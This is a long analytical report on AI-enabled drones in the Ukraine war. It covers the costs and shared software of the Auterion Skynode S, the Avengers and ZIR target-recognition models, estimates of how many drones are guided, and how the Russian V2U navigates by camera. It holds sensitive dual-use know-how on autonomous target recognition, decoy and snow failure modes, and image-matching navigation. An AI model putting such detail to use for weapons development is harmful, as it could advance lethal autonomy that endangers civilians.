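Auterion's *Datasheet* lists a processor with four ARM Cortex-A53 cores at 1.8 GHz and a neural processing unit (a circuit specialised for running neural networks) rated at 2.3 TOPS. The Cortex-A53 is an old, modest design used in many cheap phones. The circuit board weighs 14 g and its heatsink another 24 g. Under load the computer draws 4 to 6 W, excluding the camera and other attached devices.

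The Skynode S datasheet lists no Nvidia part, although some articles call the computer Nvidia-based. They may be confusing it with Auterion's AI Node, which uses an Nvidia Jetson computer. *Auterion Launches NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX-Powered AI Node* gives the AI Node's speed as up to 21 TOPS, about nine times that of the Skynode S.

A rated speed of 2.3 TOPS is more than enough for terminal guidance. A recognition network that needs 300 billion operations a second would use only about 13 percent of it. The computer's weight and power draw also matter little. The board and heatsink take up about 4 percent of a 1 kg payload. The computer draws 6 W, or 1.5 watt-hours over a 15-minute flight, while the motors of a loaded 10-inch quadcopter draw hundreds of watts.

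Auterion describes the Skynode S as a combined flight controller and mission computer that can control up to eight motors or servos. A factory that installs it can therefore leave out the separate flight controller that a drone with the TFL-1 needs.

### What $1,515 buys

Dividing $50 million by 33,000 gives about $1,515 per kit, which is 15 to 30 times the price of a TFL-1. Hardware explains part of the difference, since Militarnyi lists a camera and a radio module along with the computer and its software. The contract may also cover integration work, training, spare parts, shipping and later updates, but the published accounts give no breakdown.

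Meier puts the second contract at $102 million, or roughly $2,050 per Shrike, including ground control stations and programme overhead but not the warhead. If a basic Shrike costs about $400, as the cheapest manually piloted drones do, about $1,650 is left for the Skynode, the ground equipment and the overhead. That is close to the first contract's $1,515, so the price of the guidance has probably not fallen much with volume.

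At $2,050, the guided Shrike is hard to justify on cost per hit alone. A $400 drone that hits 20 percent of the time costs $2,000 per hit, slightly less than a Shrike that never misses. The Shrike compares better under heavy jamming, which stops roughly nine in ten manually flown FPV drones, according to *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot* (Macaulay, 2026). If the tenth $400 drone always hits, each hit costs $4,000, and the Shrike breaks even at a hit rate of 51 percent. A $500 drone with a cheap Ukrainian module would break even at 12.5 percent.

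These figures leave out the warheads and the crews. Macaulay puts an FPV team at three to six people, and a team that needs two flights per target instead of ten spends much less time exposed near the front. Kyiv isn't paying for the Shrikes, so they are well worth having for Ukraine. Germany might still get more hits for its money by buying Ukrainian modules, if they work about as well and the factories could make enough of them.

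### One update for drones of many makers

The Skynode S runs Auterion's operating system and PX4, an open-source autopilot. The operating system sits between the guidance software and the particular drone, and each airframe has its own settings. Auterion can therefore improve its tracker once and send the new version to drones from several makers. A developer that writes software for one camera and one board has to adapt it for every other combination.

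Meier says that improvements reach the entire fleet at once. This is an advantage when Russian tactics change every few weeks, but "at once" is optimistic, because somebody has to load the update onto drones that may be in crates, and the update must work on airframes with different weights and cameras.

Installing the module also takes work. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes the process as far from "plug-and-play", because a guidance system designed for one camera or computer often has to work on a drone that has a different one. A common board removes the computer mismatch, but the cameras can still differ. KSE Institute adds that many developers respond by selling hardware and software as one product. The German order does the same by combining one computer with one type of drone before shipping. The Pentagon's 33,000 kits still had to go into drones,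 so the number delivered is an upper limit on the number that flew.

Breaking Defense reports that Auterion plans to add swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, to the Skynode S through later software. Software also determines how targets are chosen. In its 2025 announcement, Auterion said that the kits turn manually operated drones into "autonomous weapons systems", but according to Rozouvan the operator designates the target, which makes the guided Shrike semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Meier writes that a human designates every target and that this is "a choice, not a technical limitation". If so, a later software version could let the same drones select their own targets.

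Shared software also spreads failures. A bad update, or a decoy that reliably fools the tracker, would affect every maker's drones together.

### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee, the FPV quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's company, automates more of the search. Its software identifies possible targets, "which the human operator then chooses from", according to a source close to the company quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). The same source confirmed in April 2026 that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had been sent tens of thousands of the first version over an undisclosed period. This is the best figure available, though a person close to the seller has an obvious interest in giving a large one.

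The company has changed its name several times. DroneXL lists White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat as earlier names, and the company now trades as Perennial Autonomy. As Swift Beat, it made an agreement with Ukraine for hundreds of thousands of drones in 2025 and more in 2026 (President of Ukraine, 2025). The agreement is a plan that also covers interceptors, reconnaissance quadcopters and larger strike drones, so it doesn't show that hundreds of thousands of Bumblebees exist.

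Soldiers of the Khartiia Brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). A company source told Janes that the drone is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous". Both statements can be true if "without a pilot" refers to the flight after an operator has chosen the target.

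### What share of drones has guidance

Nobody publishes a count of Ukrainian drones with onboard guidance. The estimates below combine reported deliveries with some guesswork, and they rely more on guesswork with each year.

| Year | FPV drones built or delivered | With onboard guidance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.2 to 1.5 million | 10,000 on order, possibly several times more in use | about 1%, probably under 5% |
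| 2025 | 3 million | perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 | 3 to 10% |
| 2026 | about 5 million, if the official plan holds | perhaps 400,000 to 1 million | 8 to 20% |

CSIS counts 10,000 AI-enhanced drones for 2024, which is 0.5 percent of the roughly 2 million drones of all kinds that Ukraine built that year. If only FPV drones are counted, the share is at most 0.7 percent, since CSIS puts their production at more than 1.5 million. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the 2025 deliveries were almost two and a half times those of 2024, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024 and a share of 0.8 percent.

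The 10,000 figure is the less reliable of the two. It covers a purchase that started that year, some of which may have arrived later, and it probably leaves out modules that brigades and volunteers bought themselves. But even 50,000 guided drones would have been only about 4 percent of the 1.2 million.

Auterion's 33,000 kits would have equipped 1.1 percent of the 3 million FPV drones delivered in 2025, assuming that all the kits arrived and went into FPV drones. Hunder (2025) wrote in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some installed in thousands of drones, and The New York Times described other companies delivering guidance computers by the tens of thousands. A total of 100,000 to 300,000 guided drones fits these descriptions. A share of 20 percent would have required 600,000, and neither report describes anything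 on that scale.

Some statements from the time suggest a much higher share. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as terminal guidance. It also quoted Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that virtually all of the country's technological weapons had elements of AI. Syrskyi's remark could cover any kind of software, but "standard issue" is harder to reconcile with The New York Times's finding that fully human-controlled drones were still far more abundant. Most units may have been familiar with guidance by then without having it on most of their drones. In the same Kyiv Independent article, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI.

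The 2026 estimate depends on a plan to build 7 million drones of all kinds, up from more than 4 million in 2025 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). Macaulay reports a target of around 19,000 FPV drones a day, or 6.9 million a year, which looks like the same plan with every drone counted as an FPV. If FPV drones make up about three-quarters of the total, as they did in 2025, the plan implies roughly 5 million of them.

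The Fourth Law makes the largest known contribution, with modules reportedly going into tens of thousands of drones a month. If that means 20,000 to 50,000 a month, the yearly total is 240,000 to 600,000. Auterion may add 67,000, and the Bumblebees and rival Ukrainian modules make up the rest of the range. The German order of 50,000 drones equals less than three days of the planned output of 19,000 a day.

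Official figures don't narrow the range. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, the same numbers that Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies* reported in April 2026. These are counts of designs and firms, so they don't show how many drones carry each system. The ministry wants all frontline drones to have AI and computer vision, which confirms that many still lacked them. But its definition includes target recognition and optical stabilisation, so it could meet that goal without putting terminal guidance on every drone.

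The share probably differs a lot between classes of drone. FPV drones with fibre-optic cables need guidance less. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply roads well behind the front may need it most, because they fly far from their operators. Axe dates their large-scale use of AI targeting to 2026, a year later than that of FPV drones. Ukraine builds only tens of thousands of these fixed-wing drones a year, so an order the size of the Pentagon's could equip a large part of a year's production, compared with about 1 percent for FPV drones.

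## Avengers and ZIR: training small models to recognise targets

Terminal guidance requires a pilot to find the target first. For software to find targets itself, developers must train a neural network on many pictures in which people have marked tanks, trucks and soldiers. Ukraine's best-known collection of such pictures belongs to Avengers, a defence ministry project that began among volunteers. ZIR System, a private company, trained a recognition model for strike drones and claims that the model can lock onto a target from 1 km away.

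### From road cameras to 5 million frames

CSIS reports that in early 2022, as Russian columns moved along Ukrainian highways, the Avengers volunteers gathered footage from fixed cameras along major roads, labelled the vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. The group's leader, Maksym Korzhenevsky, said in dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022* that the digital ministry was the first to believe in the idea and was easier to persuade than the military.

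The models lost much of their value when Russia retreated from northern Ukraine and its vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras. A roadside camera always has the same height and angle, and a network trained on its pictures learns to recognise vehicles from that view. A drone may look straight down from high altitude or sideways from treetop height, so the wheels that identify a truck in roadside pictures may not be visible. The team had to start again with drone footage.

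The ministry didn't have enough staff to label the footage, so volunteers and companies helped. The team wrote common rules for them, covering matters such as resolution, season and the data recorded with each video. Without such rules, one person might mark a truck half hidden by trees while another skips it, and the network would learn from contradictory labels. CSIS calls the result a "universal military data set". Developers can filter it, for instance by the kind of drone that took the footage.

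The team also built a test set that shares no content with the training data. It includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if one went into training and the next into the test, the network could score well just by having memorised that particular tank.

By August 2026 the data set had reached 5 million annotated frames, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. RBC-Ukraine reported in March 2026 that the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, so they are far more varied than the same number of consecutive frames from a few cameras, which would make 46 hours of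 video at 30 frames a second.

The ministry calls a data set of this scale and quality "virtually impossible" for a private company to build. The main obstacle is probably the footage, which a company can't easily get, rather than the labelling. At 10 seconds a frame, labelling 5 million frames would take about 14,000 hours, or seven people working for a year. Even at a minute a frame, a well-funded company could pay for the work.

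### Allies can train on the data but not download it

In 2025, CSIS reported that vetted outside developers could train models on selected footage inside the platform's protected environment, and that a drone maker could ask for footage that matched its own camera and flying height. In 2026 the ministry turned this into a licensing scheme called Avengers Labs. The cabinet set the terms in March, and the ministry announced in August that Ukrainian companies could apply if they had no ties to Russia and were not under sanctions.

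Britain became the first foreign partner on August 24, as Antoniuk reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for systems that keep working without communications or satellite navigation, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). When Denmark joined in November, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence again put the data set at 5 million frames in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), so either the data set had hardly grown since August or the ministry was using a round number.

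Partners can train, adjust and test models on the platform, and Denmark may use the results in its own defence projects, but neither country gets direct access to the pictures. Livingstone adds that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The restrictions also protect something Ukraine could sell. Korzhenevsky says foreign partners are willing to pay for access alone. However, a company that can't freely inspect the pictures is less likely to notice mistakes in their labels.

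It is too early to tell how much the allies will gain. According to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026), the first two British projects concern low-power AI chips for unmanned systems and fibre-optic cables that work as sensors. Only the chips have an obvious connection to recognition on board a drone.

Ukrainian companies have another source of data, the Brave1 Dataroom, which the government set up with the American software company Palantir. It focuses on aerial targets such as Shaheds, and more than 100 companies use it, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

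### How a detector turns pixels into boxes

CSIS names convolutional neural networks as one of the main techniques in Ukrainian recognition software. Such a network processes a black-and-white image as a grid of brightness values, using filters, which are much smaller grids of numbers, often three by three. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each filter number by the brightness value beneath it and adds up the results.

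Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On a patch of even brightness, the weighted sum of the pixels is zero. On a patch with brightness 20 on the left and 200 on the right, it is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. Sliding the filter across the whole image maps where dark changes to bright from left to right, such as the side of a truck against snow.

A network has many filters in each layer, and each layer works on the maps from the layer before. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to combinations of edges, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The filters start out random and are learned during training rather than designed by hand.

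The maps also shrink along the way, because fewer cells take less computing. A typical detector reduces an image 640 pixels wide to maps 80, 40 and 20 cells wide. For each cell, it calculates four numbers that give the position and size of a box, and one score per class, such as 0.81 for "tank" and 0.12 for "truck". Neighbouring cells often produce boxes for the same tank, so many detectors keep the box with the highest score and delete others that largely overlap it.

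When a network labels an object a tank with a score of 0.81, it may be right less than 81 percent of the time. Networks often give scores that are too high, especially for pictures unlike those they were trained on. To find out how often a score of 0.81 is right, developers have to count the correct and incorrect answers with that score on a test set.

The shrinking makes distant vehicles hard to recognise. In a map 80 cells wide, each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels of the original image. A vehicle 3 m wide at 500 m is only about 7 pixels wide even through a 30-degree lens on a 640-pixel camera, so it can fit into one cell. Computer-vision researchers usually call an object small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, and this vehicle covers far less.

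Civilian research also shows that small objects are hard to detect from the air, even when nobody is trying to hide them. On VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage used to compare detectors, compact networks have typically scored well below 50 percent on average precision, a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms. The footage shows mostly streets with pedestrians and traffic, so the scores cannot be applied to tanks.

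### What "70 percent of targets" leaves out

A detector produces many boxes with low scores, and its users need a cut-off below which the software ignores them. A low cut-off finds more real vehicles but also reports more sheds and bushes. The following numbers are invented, for footage containing 100 real vehicles:

| Cut-off | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct |
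|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 15 | 60 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 18 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 45 | 55 | 3 | 94% |

All three rows describe the same network. An analyst looking for hidden artillery might accept the false alarms in the first row, because dismissing each one takes a few seconds. For a drone that attacks whatever it recognises, 60 false alarms would be disastrous, and even three could mean three strikes on the wrong object.

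The Ukrainian defence ministry publishes figures for only one side of this trade-off. In 2025 it announced that Avengers could identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams, taking 2.2 seconds for each (*Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence). That October, Defence Minister Shmyhal gave the same two figures for "unique equipment units" and said that night detection was still in preparation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). In August 2026 the ministry claimed that Avengers identified 70 percent of "all enemy targets", by day and by night, and processed more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Another ministry article from 2026 limits the 70 percent to equipment.

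If Avengers kept its rate at 70 percent while adding night footage and perhaps infantry, it improved a great deal, because both are harder to recognise than tanks in daylight. But the ministry may have repeated an old number with looser wording. None of these announcements describes the test footage or explains how the ministry knows how many targets the software missed.

Counting "unique units" also makes the task easier than it sounds, because a system can find 70 percent of vehicles while missing them in most individual frames. Suppose a vehicle is visible for two seconds, or 60 frames, and the network has a 2 percent chance of finding it in each. If the frames were independent, the chance of finding it at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70 percent. Real frames are far from independent, since a tank under a tree is hidden in all of them, so the true rate per frame is surely much higher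 than 2 percent.

False alarms add up in the same way. A ten-minute flight at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames, so a network that wrongly reports a vehicle in one frame out of 1,000 would raise 18 false alarms. Software can remove many of them by requiring the network to detect an object in several consecutive frames, but this doesn't help with a shed that looks like a truck from every angle.

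Avengers' rate of false alarms doesn't appear to be public. The ministry probably knows it, because CSIS writes that the separate test set was meant to measure false positives. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, but that rate doesn't measure errors with images. An earlier ministry claim, in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, gives the number of detections but not the number of mistakes. Korzhenevsky, who created Avengers, believes that some models made with it may be the best in the world, but no public test supports or refutes this.

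The 70 percent applies to software that analyses streams for DELTA's users, not to a computer on an FPV drone. The main difference is the time available. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers 55 m in 2.2 seconds, so a delay that matters little to an analyst can take up much of an attack run. An FPV drone also has a cheaper camera than most reconnaissance drones and a smaller computer than a server, so its recognition rate is probably lower.

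### Why several small models beat one large one

According to CSIS, the Avengers team and outside developers working with it found that small, specialised models were much more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model. They therefore trained separate models for particular drones or for satellite images. They concentrated on small objects in poor footage, which people find hardest to see.

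The likely reason is that a small network has few numbers to adjust, perhaps a few million. If it has to handle satellite images, high-altitude video and FPV footage, those numbers must cover every size and angle at which a tank can appear. If it handles only footage from one type of drone at its usual height, tanks appear at about the same size every time, and the network can use its limited capacity to tell them apart from trucks and bushes.

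CSIS doesn't give accuracy figures for either approach, so the size of the advantage is unknown, and it may not hold in general. In most areas of machine learning, a large network trained on varied data beats a small one if the user has enough computing power to run it. Ukraine often doesn't, and not only because its drones carry cheap chips. When CSIS described the ministry's system, even the ministry was saving computing power by running automatic post-flight analysis only on the most difficult footage.

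Specialised models also have drawbacks. Somebody has to maintain them all and install the right one, and a model trained on reconnaissance video may fail on an FPV drone, where a truck grows from a few pixels to fill the picture within seconds. A large shared data set makes these problems easier to manage, because developers can filter it for each new model instead of collecting footage from scratch.

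### ZIR's lock at 1 km

ZIR System unveiled its software in November 2024, according to Diakonov's *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets* (2024). Like the TFL-1, the module contains a camera and a small computer, but its software looks for targets by itself and can follow several at once. Diakonov writes that it recognises seven types of target but lists eight: infantry, cars, minivans, lorries, air defence systems, artillery, tanks and armoured vehicles. Tanks and armoured vehicles may form a single class.

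The accounts also differ on the training data. CSIS describes it as open-source, while the developer told Militarnyi that the company had used a specially created database (*Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones*). Both can be right if ZIR collected public videos and labelled them itself.

Public war footage is plentiful but biased. Military units mostly publish successful attacks, in which the target is easy to see. They rarely publish the long stretches of empty fields that a network needs to learn what is not a target. Many clips also have crosshairs or text on the screen. A network can learn to associate these marks with tanks and then perform worse on clean images from the drone's camera. Nothing published shows whether ZIR has this problem or how the company guards against it.

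CSIS reports that ZIR detects targets automatically and locks onto them from 1 km away. According to the developer's figures in Militarnyi, the software recognises targets at 150 to 800 m, depending on their type, and can lock on at up to 1,000 m. So at 1,000 m it can apparently follow an object that it cannot yet classify.

The developer didn't say which targets it recognises at 150 m, but people are the obvious candidates. A person half a metre wide at 150 m looks nearly as wide on camera as a 3 m vehicle at 800 m. On a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 30-degree view, the person would be 8 pixels wide and the vehicle 9, so both ends of the range are plausible for a good camera with a narrow lens. On a 640-pixel camera with the 90-degree view common on FPV drones, both would be about one pixel wide, which is too small to recognise.

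CSIS also credits ZIR with a precision of roughly 90 cm and the ability to hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h. These figures describe steering and probably come from the company, which doesn't seem to have published how often its software misses a target or reports one that isn't there. ZIR's range of 800 m is well beyond what the manufacturer who called the technology "raw" thought possible with FPV cameras, but without error rates there is no way to tell how often ZIR achieves it.

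### Decoys, snow and heat

Both armies set up inflatable tanks and dummy artillery. CSIS writes in one place that these decoys confuse recognition software and in another that AI helps to identify them, but gives no test results for either claim. A detector trained on ordinary pictures detects tanks by their shape and surface, which a good decoy reproduces. A thermal camera may show that a decoy gives off no engine heat, but the engine of a real tank is also cold after it has been parked all night.

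Snow hides tracks and edges, and a network trained on green fields may have had no white-painted vehicles in its training data. The labelling rules include the season partly so that developers can check whether winter is missing from their data. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, claims that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles "even in fog, snow, or low light". CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that can significantly reduce the effectiveness of cameras. Both can be true, because Digital State claims only that detection is possible, not how often it succeeds.

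Models need separate training data for thermal images. These images show temperature, so paint and shadows disappear, while a warm engine or exhaust stands out. The same truck looks different after an hour's drive and after a cold night, and sunshine can make a burnt-out wreck as warm as a working vehicle. Ukraine has thermal images because its sensors include thermal cameras, and the ministry's claim that targets can be detected at night suggests that the team has made progress since October 2025. The ministry has not released a separate error rate for thermal images, which would show how much progress the team has made.

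A vehicle missing from the training data causes a different kind of error. The network can only assign the classes it was trained on, so it may miss a tank under a home-made metal shed, or label a combine harvester "armoured vehicle" because no other class fits better. Avengers' test set, which includes nets and bushes, measures how well models recognise vehicles under disguises the team has already seen, but not under new ones.

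### Telling civilians from soldiers

ZIR's list of classes includes cars and minivans. Soldiers on both sides use civilian vehicles, so a car may be a legitimate target, but the label "car" does not identify who is inside. The list has a class for infantry but none for civilians. A detector whose only class for people is "infantry" may label anyone on foot as infantry, unless its developers trained it on enough images of civilians marked as something to ignore.

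More classes would not solve the problem at a distance. At 150 m, each pixel from the better camera in the example covers about 6 cm. A rifle and a spade would both show up as a line roughly one pixel thick, and a strip of coloured tape on a sleeve would be one or two pixels wide. Even a sharp picture can't settle every case, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded wears the same uniform as one who is fighting.

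There is no public figure for how often Avengers or ZIR wrongly classifies a civilian as a soldier. Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, acknowledged in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that machines make mistakes as people do. He could imagine an automatic gun turret working alone if the enemy's direction of attack were clear and no friendly forces were nearby, but less readily where civilians might be present. For now, he said, his centre has the software make recommendations and a human decide.

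That human can prevent a mistake only by having information the software lacks, for example from a reconnaissance crew that has watched soldiers unload ammunition from the minivan.

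## V2U: navigating by camera without an operator

The V2U is a small Russian fixed-wing attack drone that appears to navigate by comparing the ground below it with stored images. Ukrainian military intelligence says it also chooses its own targets. Some V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in late 2025 had no radio through which a person could have approved a strike, so the claim deserves more attention than most claims of drone autonomy.

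### What recovered drones contain

Ukrainian intelligence first noticed the V2U at a military show in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. A catapult launches the drone, and an electric motor drives its propeller. The 2.9 kg warhead combines a shaped charge, which pierces armour, with fragments and an incendiary effect. The drone's manufacturer is unclear.

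Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* gives a wingspan of 1.2 m, a payload of up to 3.5 kg, a cruising speed of 60 km/h and a flight time of up to an hour, which allows a range of up to 60 km in still air. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as Flash, has estimated the range at 40–60 km and, separately, at 80 km. The higher figure would require a tailwind or a bigger battery. A petrol version reportedly flies at least 100 km and may have hit Odesa in May 2025.

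| Part | What Ukrainian specialists found in 2025 | Probable use |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer | Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese Leetop board | Recognising objects, matching images |
| Camera | Sony image sensor | Navigation, target search, piloting by video |
| Storage | Chinese 128 GB solid-state drive | Terrain pictures |
| Laser rangefinder | Chinese, pointing down | Height above the ground, perhaps terrain contours |
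| Satellite receiver | A single module | Position when nobody is jamming |
| Modem | Router for the mobile-phone network, with a Ukrainian SIM card | Video and control |

Sources disagree on the model of the Leetop board. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) identifies it as the A203. Long War Journal and the April CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) identify it as the A603, which is more likely because Leetop sells that model for Orin modules. The Orin is a civilian product that still reaches Russia despite sanctions.

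Ukrainian intelligence concluded from the V2U's single satellite receiver that Russia had probably given up on satellite navigation for this drone because of Ukrainian jamming. The agency also described navigation by camera as only "likely" in a statement quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*. The drone's camera, computer and large drive support that inference, but they could also serve other purposes.

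According to Long War Journal, Beskrestnov said in mid-May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day across several areas of the front. At that pace, Russia would have flown 900 to 1,500 a month. Bondar reports about 400 launches of the Lancet and 2,200 of the Molniya-2, a cheap foam-and-plywood attack drone, in September 2025. If Beskrestnov's figure was right and the pace lasted, the V2U was beyond testing and in regular combat use.

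### Measuring movement from one picture to the next

Visual navigation starts with two successive pictures of the ground. The software picks out small distinctive patches in the first picture, such as the corner of a field or a fork in a track, and looks for the same patches in the second. If they have all moved down the picture by three pixels, the drone has flown forward by the distance that three pixels cover on the ground.

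That distance depends on the drone's height. For a camera pointing straight down, the formula used for the TFL-1's camera can be rearranged to give g, the width of ground in metres that one pixel covers:

g = 2h × tan(θ / 2) / W

where h is the height in metres, and θ and W are again the angle of view and the image width in pixels. At 200 m, with a 60-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, g is 0.18 m. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 0.56 m between frames at 30 frames a second, so the ground moves by about three pixels per frame.

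The picture also moves when the drone tilts. At 200 m, one degree of tilt shifts the view by 3.5 m, as much as six frames of forward flight. The software has to measure the tilt with gyroscopes and subtract its effect. It also needs an accurate height, which is one good reason to carry a laser rangefinder. If the software uses a height of 204 m when the true height is 200 m, every distance it calculates is 2 percent too long.

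### How the error grows to a kilometre

Adding up the small movements gives the drone's position relative to its launch point, but the errors add up as well. They grow more slowly when they partly cancel out.

A 50 km flight at 60 km/h lasts 50 minutes and produces 90,000 frames. If each step is wrong by a random 0.1 m, sometimes too long and sometimes too short, the errors mostly cancel. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 0.1 × √90,000 = 30 m. A wrong height or a badly calibrated lens makes every step wrong in the same direction, so the errors add up. A steady 2 percent error over 50 km puts the drone 1 km from its estimated position. A heading that is off by one degree would add another 870 m to one side.

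A drone aimed at a bridge's coordinates will miss if its navigation is off by 1 km. Target recognition makes up for some of this weakness, because a drone looking for vehicles along a road only has to find the road.

### Correcting the position with stored pictures

The software corrects the drift by comparing the camera's view with a stored satellite image. It first rotates and scales the view to fit the map. Then it tries the view at many positions around the drone's estimated location and calculates how well the pixels agree at each. It takes the best match as the drone's location, and drift builds up again from nearly zero.

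Frequent corrections keep this search small. After 2 km, a 2 percent drift amounts to 40 m, or 80 pixels in each direction on a map with half-metre pixels, so the software has about 26,000 positions to try. Comparing a patch of 200 by 200 pixels at each position takes about a billion pixel comparisons every two minutes. That averages 9 million a second, fewer than the simple tracker described for the TFL-1 makes. If the drone waited until the drift had reached 1 km, it would have to try 16 million positions and make 640 billion comparisons. Real systems reduce the work by searching a coarse version of the map first.

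Cruise missiles navigated by matching images of the terrain long before today's neural networks. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026, notes that American Tomahawks did this in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does it with an Intel i386, a 1985 processor design that runs at about 25 MHz, in a unit weighing about 20 kg. Molfar says a credit-card-sized board comparable to a Raspberry Pi 4, a popular hobby computer, is now enough.

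The map takes up more space than the software but fits easily on the V2U's drive. A strip 80 km long and 10 km wide, at half a metre per pixel, measures 160,000 by 20,000 pixels, or 3.2 billion pixels. In black and white, with one byte per pixel, that is 3.2 GB, or 2.5 percent of a 128 GB drive. The drone loads only the part of the map around its estimated position, so a bigger map needs more storage but not a faster chip.

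The V2U's storage drives have grown since 2025. They used to hold 128 GB and now hold 2, 3 or sometimes 4 TB, Beskrestnov said in an interview that the Russian state broadcaster RT quoted second-hand in *Russia Has Long Used Such Technologies* (2026). He took this as a sign that the onboard neural networks were growing. Maps or recorded video are a better explanation, because he also said that the drones run YOLOv5, a free object detector from 2020 whose largest standard version is under 1 GB. A black-and-white map of all of Ukraine at half a metre per pixel would take up about 2.4 TB.

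The laser rangefinder may provide a second way to correct the V2U's estimate of its position. A drone flying low and level can measure how the ground rises and falls beneath it and compare this profile with a stored map, according to Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of RUSI, a London defence think tank, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. This method works in the dark, when an ordinary camera captures little. But the rangefinder also helps measure movement, so its presence doesn't prove that the V2U compares terrain with a map.

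At least one other Russian drone probably navigates this way. The Institute for the Study of War cites Russian drone experts who said that the Tyuvik's autopilot relies on stored maps and image recognition.

### Night, snow and ploughed fields

Image matching fails when the camera can't see the ground, or when the ground no longer looks like the stored image. Darkness is the most common problem. A thermal camera could see at night, but a warm road may look bright in a thermal image and dark in an ordinary satellite image.

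Snow hides the boundaries between fields and can bury small tracks, so a picture taken in July may be of little use in January. Rivers and woods usually remain recognisable. Fog and low cloud block the view completely, although the V2U flies low enough to stay under most cloud.

Other places have too few distinct features to match. Over a large wheat field, thousands of positions on the map fit the camera's view about equally well. Open water is worse, because moving waves also cause errors in the software that measures motion. Flying low makes matching harder, since from 50 m a 60-degree lens covers a strip of ground only 58 m wide, which may contain nothing but grass. Contour matching has a similar weakness over flat steppe, where the height of the ground hardly varies.

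War also changes the ground. Shelling removes buildings and tree lines, and troops dig new trenches and make new tracks. A picture of the Kakhovka reservoir taken before its dam was destroyed in June 2023 shows a lake where there is now mostly land. An army can buy newer satellite pictures, but it has to load them onto the drones before launch.

A short gap between matches does little harm. At 2 percent drift, flying 5 km without a match adds 100 m of error, and the software can recover by searching a somewhat larger area. A false match is more dangerous because the software then treats a wrong position as accurate. Good software rejects a match that is far from where the drone could plausibly be. The V2U's actual drift isn't public, nor is how well it handles gaps and false matches.

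### Coloured wings

V2Us often fly in groups of two to about six. Bondar describes groups of six or seven flying at staggered heights so that each drone can see the others. When air defences shoot one down, the rest reportedly take evasive action and then regroup. Photographs show that the drones' wings carry different colours. Beskrestnov thinks the colours help the drones recognise one another and stay in formation, but Bondar calls this explanation an inference that cannot be confirmed with certainty.

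The idea is at least feasible. With the camera from the earlier example, a wing 1.2 m across would be about 27 pixels wide at 50 m, enough to make out a block of colour. At 200 m it would be 7 pixels wide, so the group would have to stay close together. The camera would also have to point towards the neighbouring drones, so one looking straight down would work poorly.

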